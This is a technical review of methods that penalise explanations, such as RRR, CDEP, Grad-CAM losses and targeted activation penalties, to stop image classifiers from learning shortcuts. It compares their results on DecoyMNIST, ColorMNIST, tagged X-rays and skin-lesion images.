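A mask over a region cannot separate a digit's colour from its shape, because both are in the same pixels. This is a problem in ColorMNIST, where each class has its own colour. Rieger and colleagues address it by setting the target contribution of each individual pixel to zero, since one pixel has a colour but no shape. They do not penalise the contributions of larger groups of pixels.

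A small example shows how a network can satisfy this penalty and still use shape. Let a and b be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and let

$$z = \text{ReLU}(a + b) - \text{ReLU}(a - b) - \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

For brightness values of zero or more, z equals twice the smaller of the two, so it responds only when both pixels are lit, as a detector for a short stroke might. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, z is 1.6. For pixel a alone, β is 1 in the first unit, 1 in the second and 0 in the third, so the score is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. The score for pixel b alone is 0.8 − 0 − 0.8 = 0. The score for the pair is 1.6. By contrast, a network that added up the red in the image would give every red pixel a nonzero score, and CDEP would penalise it.

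Input gradients cannot capture this distinction. In the example, the gradient with respect to b is 2, because b is the dimmer pixel and limits the output. An RRR penalty on all the pixels would discourage the stroke detector along with the colour detector.

Decomposing every pixel of every image would take too long, so Rieger and colleagues sample pixels for each batch, in proportion to how often digits cover them in the training set. The user doesn't have to draw masks but must know that the shortcut is a property of single pixels.

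The penalty does not fully rule out colour. If a and b are both values in the red channel, the stroke detector also detects pairs of red pixels, and its single-pixel scores are still zero. This may be one reason CDEP moved the network only partly from colour to shape. The trick also does not help against a decoy square, for which one would mark the whole square as a group.

### Grad-CAM and RRR-G

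Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 as a way to show which parts of an image support a given class. It uses the maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last. Write A_k for the map in channel k, with H rows and W columns, and S_c for the network's score for class c. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over all positions in that channel. It then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

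$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{k,uv}}, \qquad G^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k \right)$$

The result, G, is a coarse map with one value for each cell of the convolutional layer. One has to enlarge it to lay it over the image.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, put this map in place of the input gradient in the RRR penalty. Friedrich and colleagues give the resulting loss, RRR-G, as

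$$L_{\text{RRR-G}} = \sum_n \left( M_n \, \text{norm}(G(X_n)) \right)^2$$

where "norm" means that they normalise the map. Without this step, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations or gradients. With it, the penalty depends on the other cells as well as the decoy's.

Suppose the program divides the map by its maximum. If the decoy cell is 1 and the digit cell is 2, the decoy's normalised score is 0.5. Raising the digit cell to 4 halves that score to 0.25 and cuts the squared penalty to a quarter, even though the decoy cell hasn't changed. This may be partly useful, since a stronger response to the digit makes the decoy relatively less important. But the decoy still adds the same amount to the class score and can still determine the prediction when the digit is faint or badly written.

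The normalisation causes another problem when the decoy is the strongest cell, as it is in a network that relies mainly on the decoy. If the decoy cell is 2 and the digit cell is 1, the decoy's score is 1. Lowering the decoy cell to 1.5 leaves its score at 1 because it is still the maximum, so the penalty does not push the decoy cell down until another cell overtakes it. In a real map, the mask usually touches several cells, and those below the maximum do provide some gradient, though lowering the maximum raises their normalised values.

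The coarse grid also mixes the decoy with the digit. In the small CNN of Friedrich and colleagues, the first layer's 5×5 filters turn the 28×28 image into a 24×24 map. With the usual 2×2 pooling, this shrinks to 12×12, and the second layer turns it into an 8×8 map. Each cell of the 8×8 map depends on 5×5 pooled cells, and therefore on 14×14 pixels of the image.

The top-left cell therefore covers a quarter of the image. A decoy in that corner fills 16 of the cell's 196 pixels, or 8%. MNIST digits lie within the central 20×20 pixels, so another 100 of the cell's pixels may contain part of the digit, and penalising the cell discourages the network from using that part too. The next cell along starts only two pixels further in and covers half of the decoy. When the program enlarges the 8×8 map to image size, each cell is 3.5 pixels across, so a four-pixel mask covers the corner cell and only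 a thin strip of its neighbours. Information about the shade can pass through those neighbours with little penalty.

A penalty on Grad-CAM maps can also miss a shortcut because of Grad-CAM's final ReLU. Class probabilities depend on the differences between class scores, so a grey square can make "3" more probable either by raising the score for "3" or by lowering the others. If it only lowers the others, the map for "3" is empty at the square and the penalty on that map is zero.

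### The two forms of HINT

HINT exists in two versions that have little in common except the idea of a reward. Selvaraju and colleagues designed the original, published in 2019 as *Taking a HINT*, for models that combine images with language. It divides the picture into regions and uses gradients to measure how sensitive the correct answer's score is to each one. People rank the same regions by importance, and the loss grows when the model's sensitivities put two regions in a different order from the human ranking.

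Friedrich and colleagues replaced the ranking with a squared error between the normalised Grad-CAM map and a mask over the digit:

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \left( \text{norm}(G(X_n)) - M_n \right)^2$$

Suppose the model gives the digit region an importance of 0.6 and the decoy region 0.4. This matches the order a person would give, so the ranking loss is zero and the model can keep using the decoy. The squared error is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32, which training can reduce by raising the digit's importance or lowering the decoy's.

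Friedrich and colleagues say that HINT rewards right reasons and is not explicitly trained to avoid shortcuts. That description fits the ranking version better than their own formula. Their mask is zero at the decoy, so any importance there adds to the loss, just as it does in RRR-G. HINT differs mainly in that much of its error comes from places unrelated to the decoy, because a digit covers many more pixels than the decoy square and the map is too coarse to follow thin strokes.

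This may also make the penalty weight hard to set. The best lambda for HINT was 1,000 on DecoyMNIST but 0.1 on DecoyFMNIST, even though the squares and networks were the same for both. RRR-G worked best with a lambda of 1 on both datasets. Results for the squared-error version are weak evidence of how the original ranking loss would perform.

### Targeted activation penalties

TAP does without an explanation of the output altogether. *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* starts from the observation that convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, so the activations caused by a tag in the corner lie near the corner of each map. TAP adds up the channels of a layer to get one activation map, A^l, and penalises the part of it that lies under the mask:

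$$A^l = \sum_{c} \text{ReLU}(Z^l_c), \qquad L_{\text{TAP}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\| D(M, l) \odot A^l \right\|_1$$

Z is the layer's output before the ReLU, c indexes its channels, and L is the number of layers. The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and D scales the mask down to the size of the layer's map.

Max-pooling with a 3×3 window first enlarges the marked area by one pixel in each direction, because activations just outside the mask also respond to the marked pixels. Average pooling then shrinks the mask to the size of the activation map. For example, max-pooling enlarges a 4×4 square in a corner to 5×5, since it can only grow inwards. If the activation map is half as wide and half as high as the image, average pooling then gives four cells a mask value of 1, four a value of 0.5 and one a value of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues found the 3×3 window a good compromise,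 because a larger one would suppress too much of the useful image.

In deep networks they penalise only some layers, spaced roughly evenly: the outputs of the four residual blocks in ResNet-18, the outputs of the four dense blocks in DenseNet-121, and the max-pooling layers in VGG-16. In their small CNN for digits, they penalise both convolutional layers. They include deeper layers because a tag may reappear there. For a ResNet-18 trained with RRR or RBR on chest X-rays, they show examples of the tag reappearing in the activations of later blocks. The information is therefore still available to the layers that follow, though this does not prove that the network uses the tag.

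Zhang and colleagues also connect TAP to RRR by proving that, in a CNN with ReLUs, optimising the activations that depend on a pixel with respect to a layer's filters is enough to set the pixel's input gradient in that layer to zero. The derivative of an activation with respect to a filter is the ReLU's slope multiplied by a patch of activations from the previous layer. That patch does not change when only the current filter changes, so, unless the patch is all zeros, the derivative can be zero only if the ReLU's slope is zero, which means the unit is off. The input gradient that passes through the unit is also multiplied by that slope, so it is zero too.

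The theorem assumes that training fully optimises the activations, but in practice the prediction loss conflicts with the penalty. It also requires the penalty to cover every cell that depends on the pixel. With two layers of 3×3 filters and no pooling, each pixel affects 5×5 cells, but TAP's enlarged mask covers only 3×3, and the gap is larger in deeper layers. Even a zero gradient at the training images does not guarantee that the shortcut is gone, as the saturation example showed for RRR.

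TAP can nevertheless do more than the theorem promises, because it penalises the activations themselves. The following table treats the hidden units that read the decoy as the channels of a map with a single cell. In all three networks, the decoy adds 1 to the logit at s = 2:

| Decoy's contribution to the logit | Input gradient | Contextual decomposition | Grad-CAM, before normalisation | Sum of activations (TAP) |
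|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU(s − 0.5) − ReLU(s − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every method gives zero for the first network at s = 2. But if the training images with s = 0 also have masks, TAP penalises the hidden unit on those images, because its activation is 1. More generally, if all the units that depend on the decoy are off for every shade, no information about the shade can reach the later layers.

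TAP penalises activations under the mask even if later layers ignore them, so it can penalise a network that does not use the decoy. For example, if the decoy's contribution is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), it is always zero, but at s = 2 the two activations still add up to 4. In deep layers, where each cell depends on a large part of the image, TAP may also suppress activations that the network needs for the real task.

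The masks for TAP don't have to come from a person. Zhang and colleagues also train a teacher network on a small clean dataset, with as little as 1% of the training images, and compute its input gradients on the contaminated images. The mask consists of every pixel whose gradient is below a threshold. If the tag has little effect on the teacher's output, the mask will include it, along with any background that also has little effect. This removes the need for annotation but requires some images known to be free of the shortcut.

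### Class prototypes and directions in latent space

Some newer Grad-CAM losses also do without masks. In *Batch-CAM*, Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025) use the average of each class's images as its prototype. One version of their loss compares each image's Grad-CAM map with the prototype of its class. The other averages the activations and gradients of all the images of a class in a training batch, computes one map from these averages, and compares that map with the prototype. They tried measuring the difference with absolute error, squared error, and SSIM, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images.

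The Batch-CAM paper reports better accuracy and closer matches to the prototypes on ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using a simple CNN, a ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design. Since neither dataset had a planted shortcut, these results do not show that Batch-CAM removes shortcuts.

The prototype loss might even strengthen shortcuts, because a prototype contains whatever the images of a class have in common. In DecoyMNIST, the average 3 has a square of brightness 45 in each corner, a quarter of the usual 180, and the loss would reward the network for giving those corners some importance. Averaging over a batch would not help, since the decoys would appear in the averaged map too. A prototype can replace a mask only if someone first removes the shortcut from it.

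Dreyer and colleagues returned to gradients in *From Hope to Safety* (2023), but moved the penalty from the pixels to a hidden layer, whose activations form what researchers call a latent space. They represent the shortcut as a direction in this space, which they estimate from examples with and without it. The penalty is the squared gradient of the output along that direction:

$$L = \left( \nabla_a f(x) \cdot h \right)^2$$

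Here a stands for the activations of the chosen layer and h for the direction of the shortcut. The annotator only has to say which images contain the shortcut, not where it is, so the method can handle a colour cast over the whole picture, for which a pixel mask would have to cover everything. The method depends on how well a single direction captures the shortcut. If the direction also captures part of the real object, the penalty will discourage the network from using that too. Like RRR, the penalty measures only a local slope.

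## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Several of these penalties have theoretical blind spots, but these hardly show in the results on DecoyMNIST. Rieger and colleagues (2020) and Friedrich and colleagues (2022) tested seven methods on it between them, and all seven reached at least 96% accuracy. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs. The first row is for networks trained on images without squares.

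| Method | DecoyMNIST, Rieger and colleagues (30 runs) | DecoyMNIST, Friedrich and colleagues (5 runs) | DecoyFMNIST, Friedrich and colleagues (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squares in the data | – | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| Unpenalised | 60.1 ± 5.1 | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 2.5 |
| RRR | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.4 |
| RBR | – | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.8 |
| Expected gradients | 97.8 ± 0.2 | – | – |
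| CDEP | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 3.5 |
| RRR-G | – | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 4.0 |
| HINT | – | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| CE (altered copies, no penalty) | – | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.8 |

On the digits, RRR, RBR and CE are as accurate as a network trained without the squares. Rieger and colleagues describe their three penalties as roughly equal, which is fair for practical purposes, but CDEP misclassifies nearly 3% of digits and RRR about 1%. Both groups found this difference independently. If the ± figures Rieger and colleagues report are standard deviations, the 1.8-point gap is nearly eight times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

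The unpenalised networks differ much more in accuracy, with 60.1% in one study and 78.9% in the other, even though both studies used almost the same architecture. How much an unpenalised network relies on the shade probably depends on details such as the optimiser and the length of training. Gains over the unpenalised network are therefore a poor basis for comparing papers. For example, CDEP gained 37 points in the first study and 18 in the second, but reached the same accuracy in both.

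### Where the methods separate

DecoyFMNIST has the same squares, but on pictures of clothing, and here the methods' results differ widely. The squares lower the unpenalised network's accuracy by 30.8 points. RRR recovers all of this loss, RBR and CE about 95%, RRR-G two thirds, CDEP 60% and HINT none.

RRR-G and CDEP also did badly on their own training images, with accuracies of 90.2% and 89.8%, compared with 98.7% for RRR and 99.5% for the unpenalised network. The training images still contain the matching squares, so a network that used them freely would get nearly every image right. Both penalties therefore had a strong effect, but they seem to have suppressed part of the clothing along with the squares. For RRR-G, the coarse Grad-CAM map is a likely cause, because its corner cell covers a quarter of the image and clothes often reach the edge. On DecoyMNIST, where the digits do not reach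 the edge and the corners are empty apart from the squares, RRR-G's training accuracy was 99.7%.

Poor fitting explains only part of the shortfall. Test accuracy was 12 points lower than training accuracy for RRR-G and 13 points lower for CDEP. A network that fits only 90% of the ordinary Fashion-MNIST training images usually does almost as well on new ones, so both networks probably still relied partly on the shade.

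HINT's 58.2% is harder to interpret, but it is better read as a sign of an unstable method than as evidence that rewards cannot work. Friedrich and colleagues assume that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the squares. But in another of their tests, HINT's accuracy on the clothing rose by 21 points with masks covering only half of the relevant pixels. They list one penalty weight per dataset for all their experiments, so a weak penalty cannot explain why the complete masks did nothing. HINT was also among the methods whose training sometimes collapsed.

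### Incomplete annotations

The half-mask test is useful because people rarely mark a region perfectly. For the methods that penalise the decoy, the mask covered half of each square. For CE, random values replaced half of the square in the added copies. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over the unpenalised network.

| Method | Digits, whole mask | Digits, half mask | Clothing, whole mask | Clothing, half mask |
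|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 19.9 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 24.2 |
| RBR | 20.2 | 17.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |
| RRR-G | 18.5 | 9.5 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| CDEP | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| HINT | 17.7 | 17.7 | −0.1 | 21.0 |
| CE | 20.0 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 3.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks work nearly as well as complete ones for every method except CE. Their figures support this for RRR and CDEP on the digit images, but with incomplete masks RRR-G loses about half of its gain on the digit images, and RBR loses almost half of its gain on the clothing images. CDEP appears to be the most robust of the penalties, but it also gained a lot from masks that marked nothing relevant, so its robustness may have little to do with the annotation.

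It is a little surprising that a mask covering half the square works at all, because the penalty does not apply to the other eight pixels, which have the same shade. But a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so training that weakens a filter's response to grey in the upper half of the square probably weakens it in the lower half too. This would not happen in a network without shared filters.

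CE fails because the shade still predicts the label in every image. The original images stay in the training set, and half of each square remains in the added copies.

Friedrich and colleagues also varied the number of masked images. RRR needed only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to be masked to overcome the squares, while CE needed considerably more.

### Repairing a network that already uses the shortcut

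People often discover a shortcut only after training. To imitate this, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks without any penalty for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), until they relied heavily on the squares, and then switched each method on. They reported that the networks recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. HINT worked here even though it had not helped on the clothing images when it was active from the start, which is another sign that it was erratic.

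When the RRR penalty came on, its value shot up and accuracy fell sharply, then recovered just as sharply. The drop is unsurprising, because the penalty is large on images that the network confidently classifies by the decoy, and after 50 epochs it classifies most of the training set this way. For a while, the penalty outweighs the prediction loss. Friedrich and colleagues think that better tuning would avoid the drop.

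They suspect tuning with RBR too, but its influence term probably also contributes to the problem. That term shrinks on images that the network classifies correctly, and a network that relies on the shortcut classifies almost the whole training set correctly.

CDEP may have a similar problem. If its softmax compares the decoy's contribution β with the remainder γ, the penalty is almost flat when β is much larger than γ. With β = 6 and γ = 0, for example, the penalty is 0.998, and lowering β to 5 only reduces it to 0.993. A very large lambda could offset the small slope, but it would also cause abrupt changes once β fell. This explanation is a guess from the formula, and Friedrich and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

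The experiment matters most for large pretrained models, which are expensive to retrain from scratch. On this evidence, RRR and RRR-G are better suited to repairing trained models than CDEP or RBR, although the networks tested were small.

### A shortcut in the same pixels as the object

The decoy squares are easy to target because a mask can isolate them. In ColorMNIST, colour and shape share the same pixels, so a mask cannot separate them. Replacing those pixels with random values, as CE does, would destroy the digit.

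The test set of Rieger and colleagues has the same digits with the colours inverted, so a network that goes by colour is almost always wrong, not just reduced to guessing. Their results from 2020, averaged over thirty runs, were:

| Method | Accuracy on ColorMNIST |
|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.2% ± 0.2 |
| RRR | 0.2% ± 0.1 |
| Expected gradients | 10.0% ± 0.1 |
| CDEP | 31.0% ± 2.3 |

The 10% accuracy with expected gradients is no better than chance. Rieger and colleagues found that the networks reached it only when the penalty was strong enough to make them give the same answer for every image. CDEP, applied to single pixels, did shift the network towards shape, and accuracy rose with the penalty weight, but the network still misread more than two thirds of the digits. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to a single brightness channel would solve the problem, and that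 they use ColorMNIST only because it makes the reliance on colour easy to measure.

They also gave expected gradients a version of the penalty that does not depend on location, following advice from its inventors. It penalises the variance between the attributions of the red, green and blue channels, on the idea that a network indifferent to colour should treat the three alike. This did no better, and a small calculation suggests why. Take a pure red pixel with channel values (1, 0, 0), a black reference pixel, and a network that responds only to total brightness, so that its gradient is g in every channel. Expected gradients multiply the gradient by the distance from the reference, which gives attributions of g, 0 and 0. Their variance is

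$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\left(g - \tfrac{g}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{g}{3}\right)^2\right] = \frac{2g^2}{9}$$

The penalty is therefore positive even for a network that ignores colour, and training can bring it to zero only by making g zero, so that the network doesn't respond to the pixel at all. That would fit the constant predictions. The variance of the plain gradients would be zero for a network that ignores colour, so the problem comes from the multiplication, not from the gradients themselves.

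ColorMNIST is the clearest case where CDEP did something the gradient penalties could not, but only by using the single-pixel hint, which RRR cannot use.

### Text tags on X-rays

Zhang and colleagues tested much deeper networks in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023), using the X-rays with planted letter tags. Doctors grade the knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a five-step scale, and each grade had its own three-letter tag.

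The experiments tested every network on images with the original tags and on images with swapped or shuffled tags. They also included reference networks trained on images without tags, to show how well a network can do the real task without the shortcut.

In their version of the DecoyMNIST test, the unpenalised network lost a lot of accuracy when the shades changed, while networks trained with TAP, RRR or RBR lost almost none and performed about equally well.

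On the chest X-rays, the unpenalised networks scored highest as long as the tags matched the diagnosis, but their scores fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues swapped the tags. TAP networks scored close to the reference networks with all three architectures, and the swap did not affect their scores. DenseNet-121 still relied on the tags when trained with RRR, as did VGG-16 with RBR, although both had scored well before the swap. On the knee images with the original tags, RRR and RBR networks made smaller errors than the TAP and reference networks, but only because they used the tags. Shuffling the tags made their errors markedly larger, while the TAP networks' errors stayed close to those of the reference networks. A second kind of planted tag, described in an appendix, supported the same conclusions.

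The penalty weights they chose for the chest X-rays show a pattern:

| Network | RRR | RBR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.001 | 100,000 (still used the tags) | 0.0000001 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 0.001 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0000001 (still used the tags) | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

In the network where RRR failed, its penalty weight was ten thousand times smaller than in the other two. RBR's weight was also smallest in the network where it failed. The penalties may have been too weak, but Zhang and colleagues tried weights up to 1 for RRR and 1,000,000,000 for RBR, and chose the weight that gave the lowest loss on validation images with swapped tags. Larger weights must have given a higher loss on those images, perhaps because they also disturbed the diagnosis. A small weight also does not always mean a weak penalty, since TAP worked in VGG-16 with a weight of 0.0000001.

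A lack of smoothing may also help explain why RRR works on the digits and struggles on the X-rays, since Heo and colleagues argue that gradient penalties depend on it. Zhang and colleagues set weight decay to 0.9 throughout, which sounds strong. In plain gradient descent, however, its effect at each step is multiplied by the learning rate, which was 0.001 for the digits and 0.00001 for the X-rays. Over 50 epochs, weight decay alone would shrink a weight in the digit network to less than a thousandth of its original size:

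$$(1 - 0.9 \times 0.001)^{10{,}550} \approx 0.00007$$

For the chest X-rays, with about 14,700 steps, the corresponding figure is

$$(1 - 0.9 \times 0.00001)^{14{,}700} \approx 0.88$$

so a weight would keep almost nine tenths of its size. The digit network was under strong pressure to be smooth and the X-ray networks were not. This calculation assumes gradient descent without momentum, and the X-ray networks also differ in depth and in having pretrained weights. Zhang and colleagues themselves put the failures down to tags reappearing in deep layers. The two explanations are compatible, but an experiment with stronger weight decay on the X-rays would help to tell them apart.

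TAP also worked on the chest X-rays without human masks. The teacher networks that supplied the masks had F1 scores of 0.869 after training on a clean 10% of the images and 0.668 after training on 1%. (The F1 score combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were right, and 1 is perfect.) Networks trained with TAP on the tagged images did better than either teacher, and the choice of teacher made very little difference. So a teacher that diagnoses poorly can still identify irrelevant regions well enough for TAP to work.

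Results were worse on the knee images. At the best threshold for turning the teacher's gradients into masks, only DenseNet-121 kept a good score, and it was still somewhat sensitive to the tags. VGG-16 relied on the tags, and ResNet-18 did not learn the task well. Raising the threshold marks more of the image and covers more of the tag, but it made DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 rely more on the tags, plausibly because the larger masks also penalise the use of parts of the knee, which favours the tag by comparison. RRR and RBR seemed to do worse than TAP with masks made from the teacher's gradients.

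### Why CDEP scores 97% in one paper and 14.5% in another

In 2023, Heo and colleagues reported an accuracy of 14.5% for CDEP on a dataset that they also call Decoy-MNIST. Their experiment has little in common with the two earlier studies except that name, so the result is not a failed replication of the 97% those studies reported.

In Heo and colleagues' version, the decoy fills half of the image and the digit fills the other half, and the two swap places at random. The original decoy is a square that takes up 2% of the image. Friedrich and colleagues give the square in each test image a random shade, which is sometimes the right one. Heo and colleagues always use the decoy of a different digit in test images, so a network that relied only on the decoy would score 0% rather than 10%. They made the task harder because all the methods had done equally well on the original.

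Heo and colleagues also used a different network, with fully connected layers of 512 units each and no convolutions. (Their appendix prints this network under the heading for skin lesions, but its 2,352 inputs and ten outputs fit only small colour images of digits.) Such a network has separate weights for every pixel, so what it learns about a digit on the left does not carry over to a digit on the right.

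The following results are averages over three runs. The "worst digit" column gives the accuracy on whichever digit the network recognised least well.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Penalty on integrated gradients | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Random alterations of the decoy | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| Worst-case alterations of the decoy | 67.6% | 51.4% |
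| Worst-case alterations and CDEP | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Worst-case alterations and RRR | 96.9% | 95.8% |

In the rows with worst-case alterations, the training program searches for the change to the masked pixels that hurts the prediction most, then trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Random alterations do much less, as expected from the linear model of Heo and colleagues. In that model, 1,176 irrelevant inputs, half of the total here, would keep 99% of the weight, compared with 62% for the original square.

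RRR also does worse on the harder task, falling from 99% to 72.5%, but CDEP falls much further. Tuning may be part of the reason. Heo and colleagues tried four penalty weights for each method, from 1 to 1,000. For RRR they also tried four strengths of weight decay, giving up to sixteen combinations, but for CDEP they kept the setting that suited the unpenalised network, giving four. Friedrich and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 1,000,000 for CDEP, a thousand times the highest value Heo and colleagues tried. But Rieger and colleagues reached 97.2% with weights no higher than 10,000, so a larger weight might not have helped.

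Adding CDEP to worst-case alterations did raise accuracy by 17 points, so CDEP may reduce a network's use of a large decoy without being able to overcome a strong reliance on it alone. Heo and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the earlier ones mainly to the much larger number of decoy pixels. Their results on photographs of plant leaves, where the whole background is a natural shortcut, are compatible with this. CDEP scored 54.2% on the worse of the two classes, about the same as no penalty (54.8%), while RRR scored 68.2%. But the CDEP figure varied by almost 25 points between runs, and the search for its penalty weight was just as narrow.

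The penalty on integrated gradients did far worse than RRR, even though it can detect saturated decoys that RRR misses, so detecting the shortcut was apparently not the main difficulty. Lowering the penalty without damaging everything else may have been harder, or the extra tuning of weight decay may have given RRR the advantage.

The 14.5% therefore applies to a large decoy, a network without convolutions and a narrow search. It does not contradict the 97%, which Friedrich and colleagues reproduced almost exactly on the original squares. But it shows that a score near 97% on those squares is weak evidence of how well a penalty handles harder shortcuts.

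Heo and colleagues also trained a small, three-layer vision transformer on their dataset. This type of network divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much each patch draws on the others. The model scored 10.0% without a penalty and only 19.0% with a penalty on its attention maps. With worst-case alterations instead, it scored 64.6%, and adding the attention penalty to them made no clear difference (63.1%). The test did not include RRR or CDEP, so it doesn't show how those two compare on transformers. It does suggest that attention maps are a weak basis for a penalty, at least in a network of this size.

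### What the choice of lambda lets the scores show

By choosing lambda on the test set, Friedrich and colleagues arrived at these values:

| Dataset | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| DecoyFMNIST | 100 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

Their scores thus show what each penalty can achieve for someone who already has test images with random squares and can pick the best setting by looking at them. Some of the winning scores will also have been lucky. The size of this effect is easy to estimate for the worst case, in which all the settings are really equally good. If the lambdas rose in steps of ten, there were nine of them, and the best of nine averages lies about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. RRR-G on the clothing had a standard deviation of 4.0 over five runs, so its inflation would be

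$$1.5 \times \frac{4.0}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

For RRR, with a standard deviation of 0.4, it would be 0.3 points. The selection therefore favours methods with more variable results, and correcting for it would widen RRR's lead over RRR-G and CDEP on the clothing. On the digits, RRR, RBR and CE differ by only a few tenths of a point, which is too little to rank them.

In practice, how accuracy varies with lambda, the penalty weight, matters as much as the best score. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, RRR was the most stable method across the whole range of lambda. RBR and CDEP needed very large weights, which made training less steady, and the Grad-CAM methods became unstable when the weight was too large.

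This stability does not extend to harder tasks. On the half-image decoys of Heo and colleagues, RRR scored 39.2% with a lambda of 5, 64.1% with 10 and 49.1% with 20. These figures need some caution because the best of them is lower than the 72.5% in the paper's main results, and the same pair of scores (64.1% on average and 28.1% for the worst digit) also appears there for group DRO, an unrelated method. One of the entries is probably a copying error. Even without the 64.1%, accuracy was about 10 points lower with a lambda of 5 than with any value from 20 to 1,000.

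Zhang and colleagues chose lambda on separate validation images with scrambled tags, so their scores are a fair estimate of how the chosen networks would do on new scrambled images. Heo and colleagues did much the same with their decoys. A hospital with tagged X-rays would have to remove or exchange the tags in at least some of its images before it could choose lambda this way. It could then also train on those images directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with their teachers. On the chest X-rays, direct training alone gave a worse classifier than combining a few clean images with a penalty on the rest.

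## Experiments with coloured patches in skin-lesion images

Many of the images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) show an elliptical coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, identify the patches as colour calibration charts. They appear only beside benign lesions, so a network can learn the natural shortcut that a patch means no cancer.

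Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of these images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant, each diagnosed by tissue analysis or expert consensus. They left out another 2,247 that lacked a definite diagnosis. About half of the benign images contain patches, and none of the malignant ones do. Nauta and colleagues later downloaded the images with the same code and found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%).

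This shortcut is less complete than the squares in DecoyMNIST. Every lesion pictured with a patch is benign, but a missing patch only raises the probability of cancer from about 11% to 19%. To classify the images without a patch, which are more than half of the total, a network still has to learn something about the lesion itself.

### Masks from colour rules

Rieger and colleagues made the masks with a program instead of drawing them by hand. An algorithm called SLIC first divides each image into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A patch usually forms its own segment because its colour differs from everything around it. The program then calculates each segment's average colour, in red, green and blue values and in hue, saturation and brightness, and keeps the segments that differ substantially from typical light skin. Different patches stand out in different ways (one,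 for example, is much more saturated than the rest of the image), so they filtered the segments in several rounds.

Nauta and colleagues reused the masks and found that some did not cover the whole patch, so they widened each one slightly. Without this step, a penalty would not apply to the edge of the patch left outside the mask. Rieger and colleagues noticed that CDEP worked better on patches whose colour was very different from light skin, and suggest that the network identifies such patches more easily. Poor masks could also explain this, because a rule that looks for colours unlike skin will have the most trouble finding skin-coloured patches.

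The rule also depends on the skin being light. This is true of the dataset, which according to Friedrich and colleagues contains only Europeans with lighter skin, but the rule would need changing for patients with darker skin.

### Opposite results for RRR

Rieger and colleagues trained only the last, fully connected layers of a pretrained VGG-16 and weighted the two classes equally in the loss. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The figures are averages over three runs.

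| Training | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, images without patches | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Unpenalised, trained without patch images | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, and its lead is larger than the spread between runs, which was below 0.006 for the AUC. But its lead over the unpenalised network is only 0.02, and simply discarding the images with patches gives about half of that improvement. The lead is also small compared with the difference between two research groups' results for the unpenalised network. Nauta and colleagues copied most of the classifier and its settings from Rieger and colleagues' code, but got an AUC of 0.89 on all images instead of 0.93.

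RRR did much worse than training without a penalty. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients makes it harder to learn relevant features. However, memory limits restricted RRR to batches of 16 and prevented a wide search of its settings. The researchers also lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 because training broke down at higher rates. They did not run expected gradients on these images because it needed too much time and memory.

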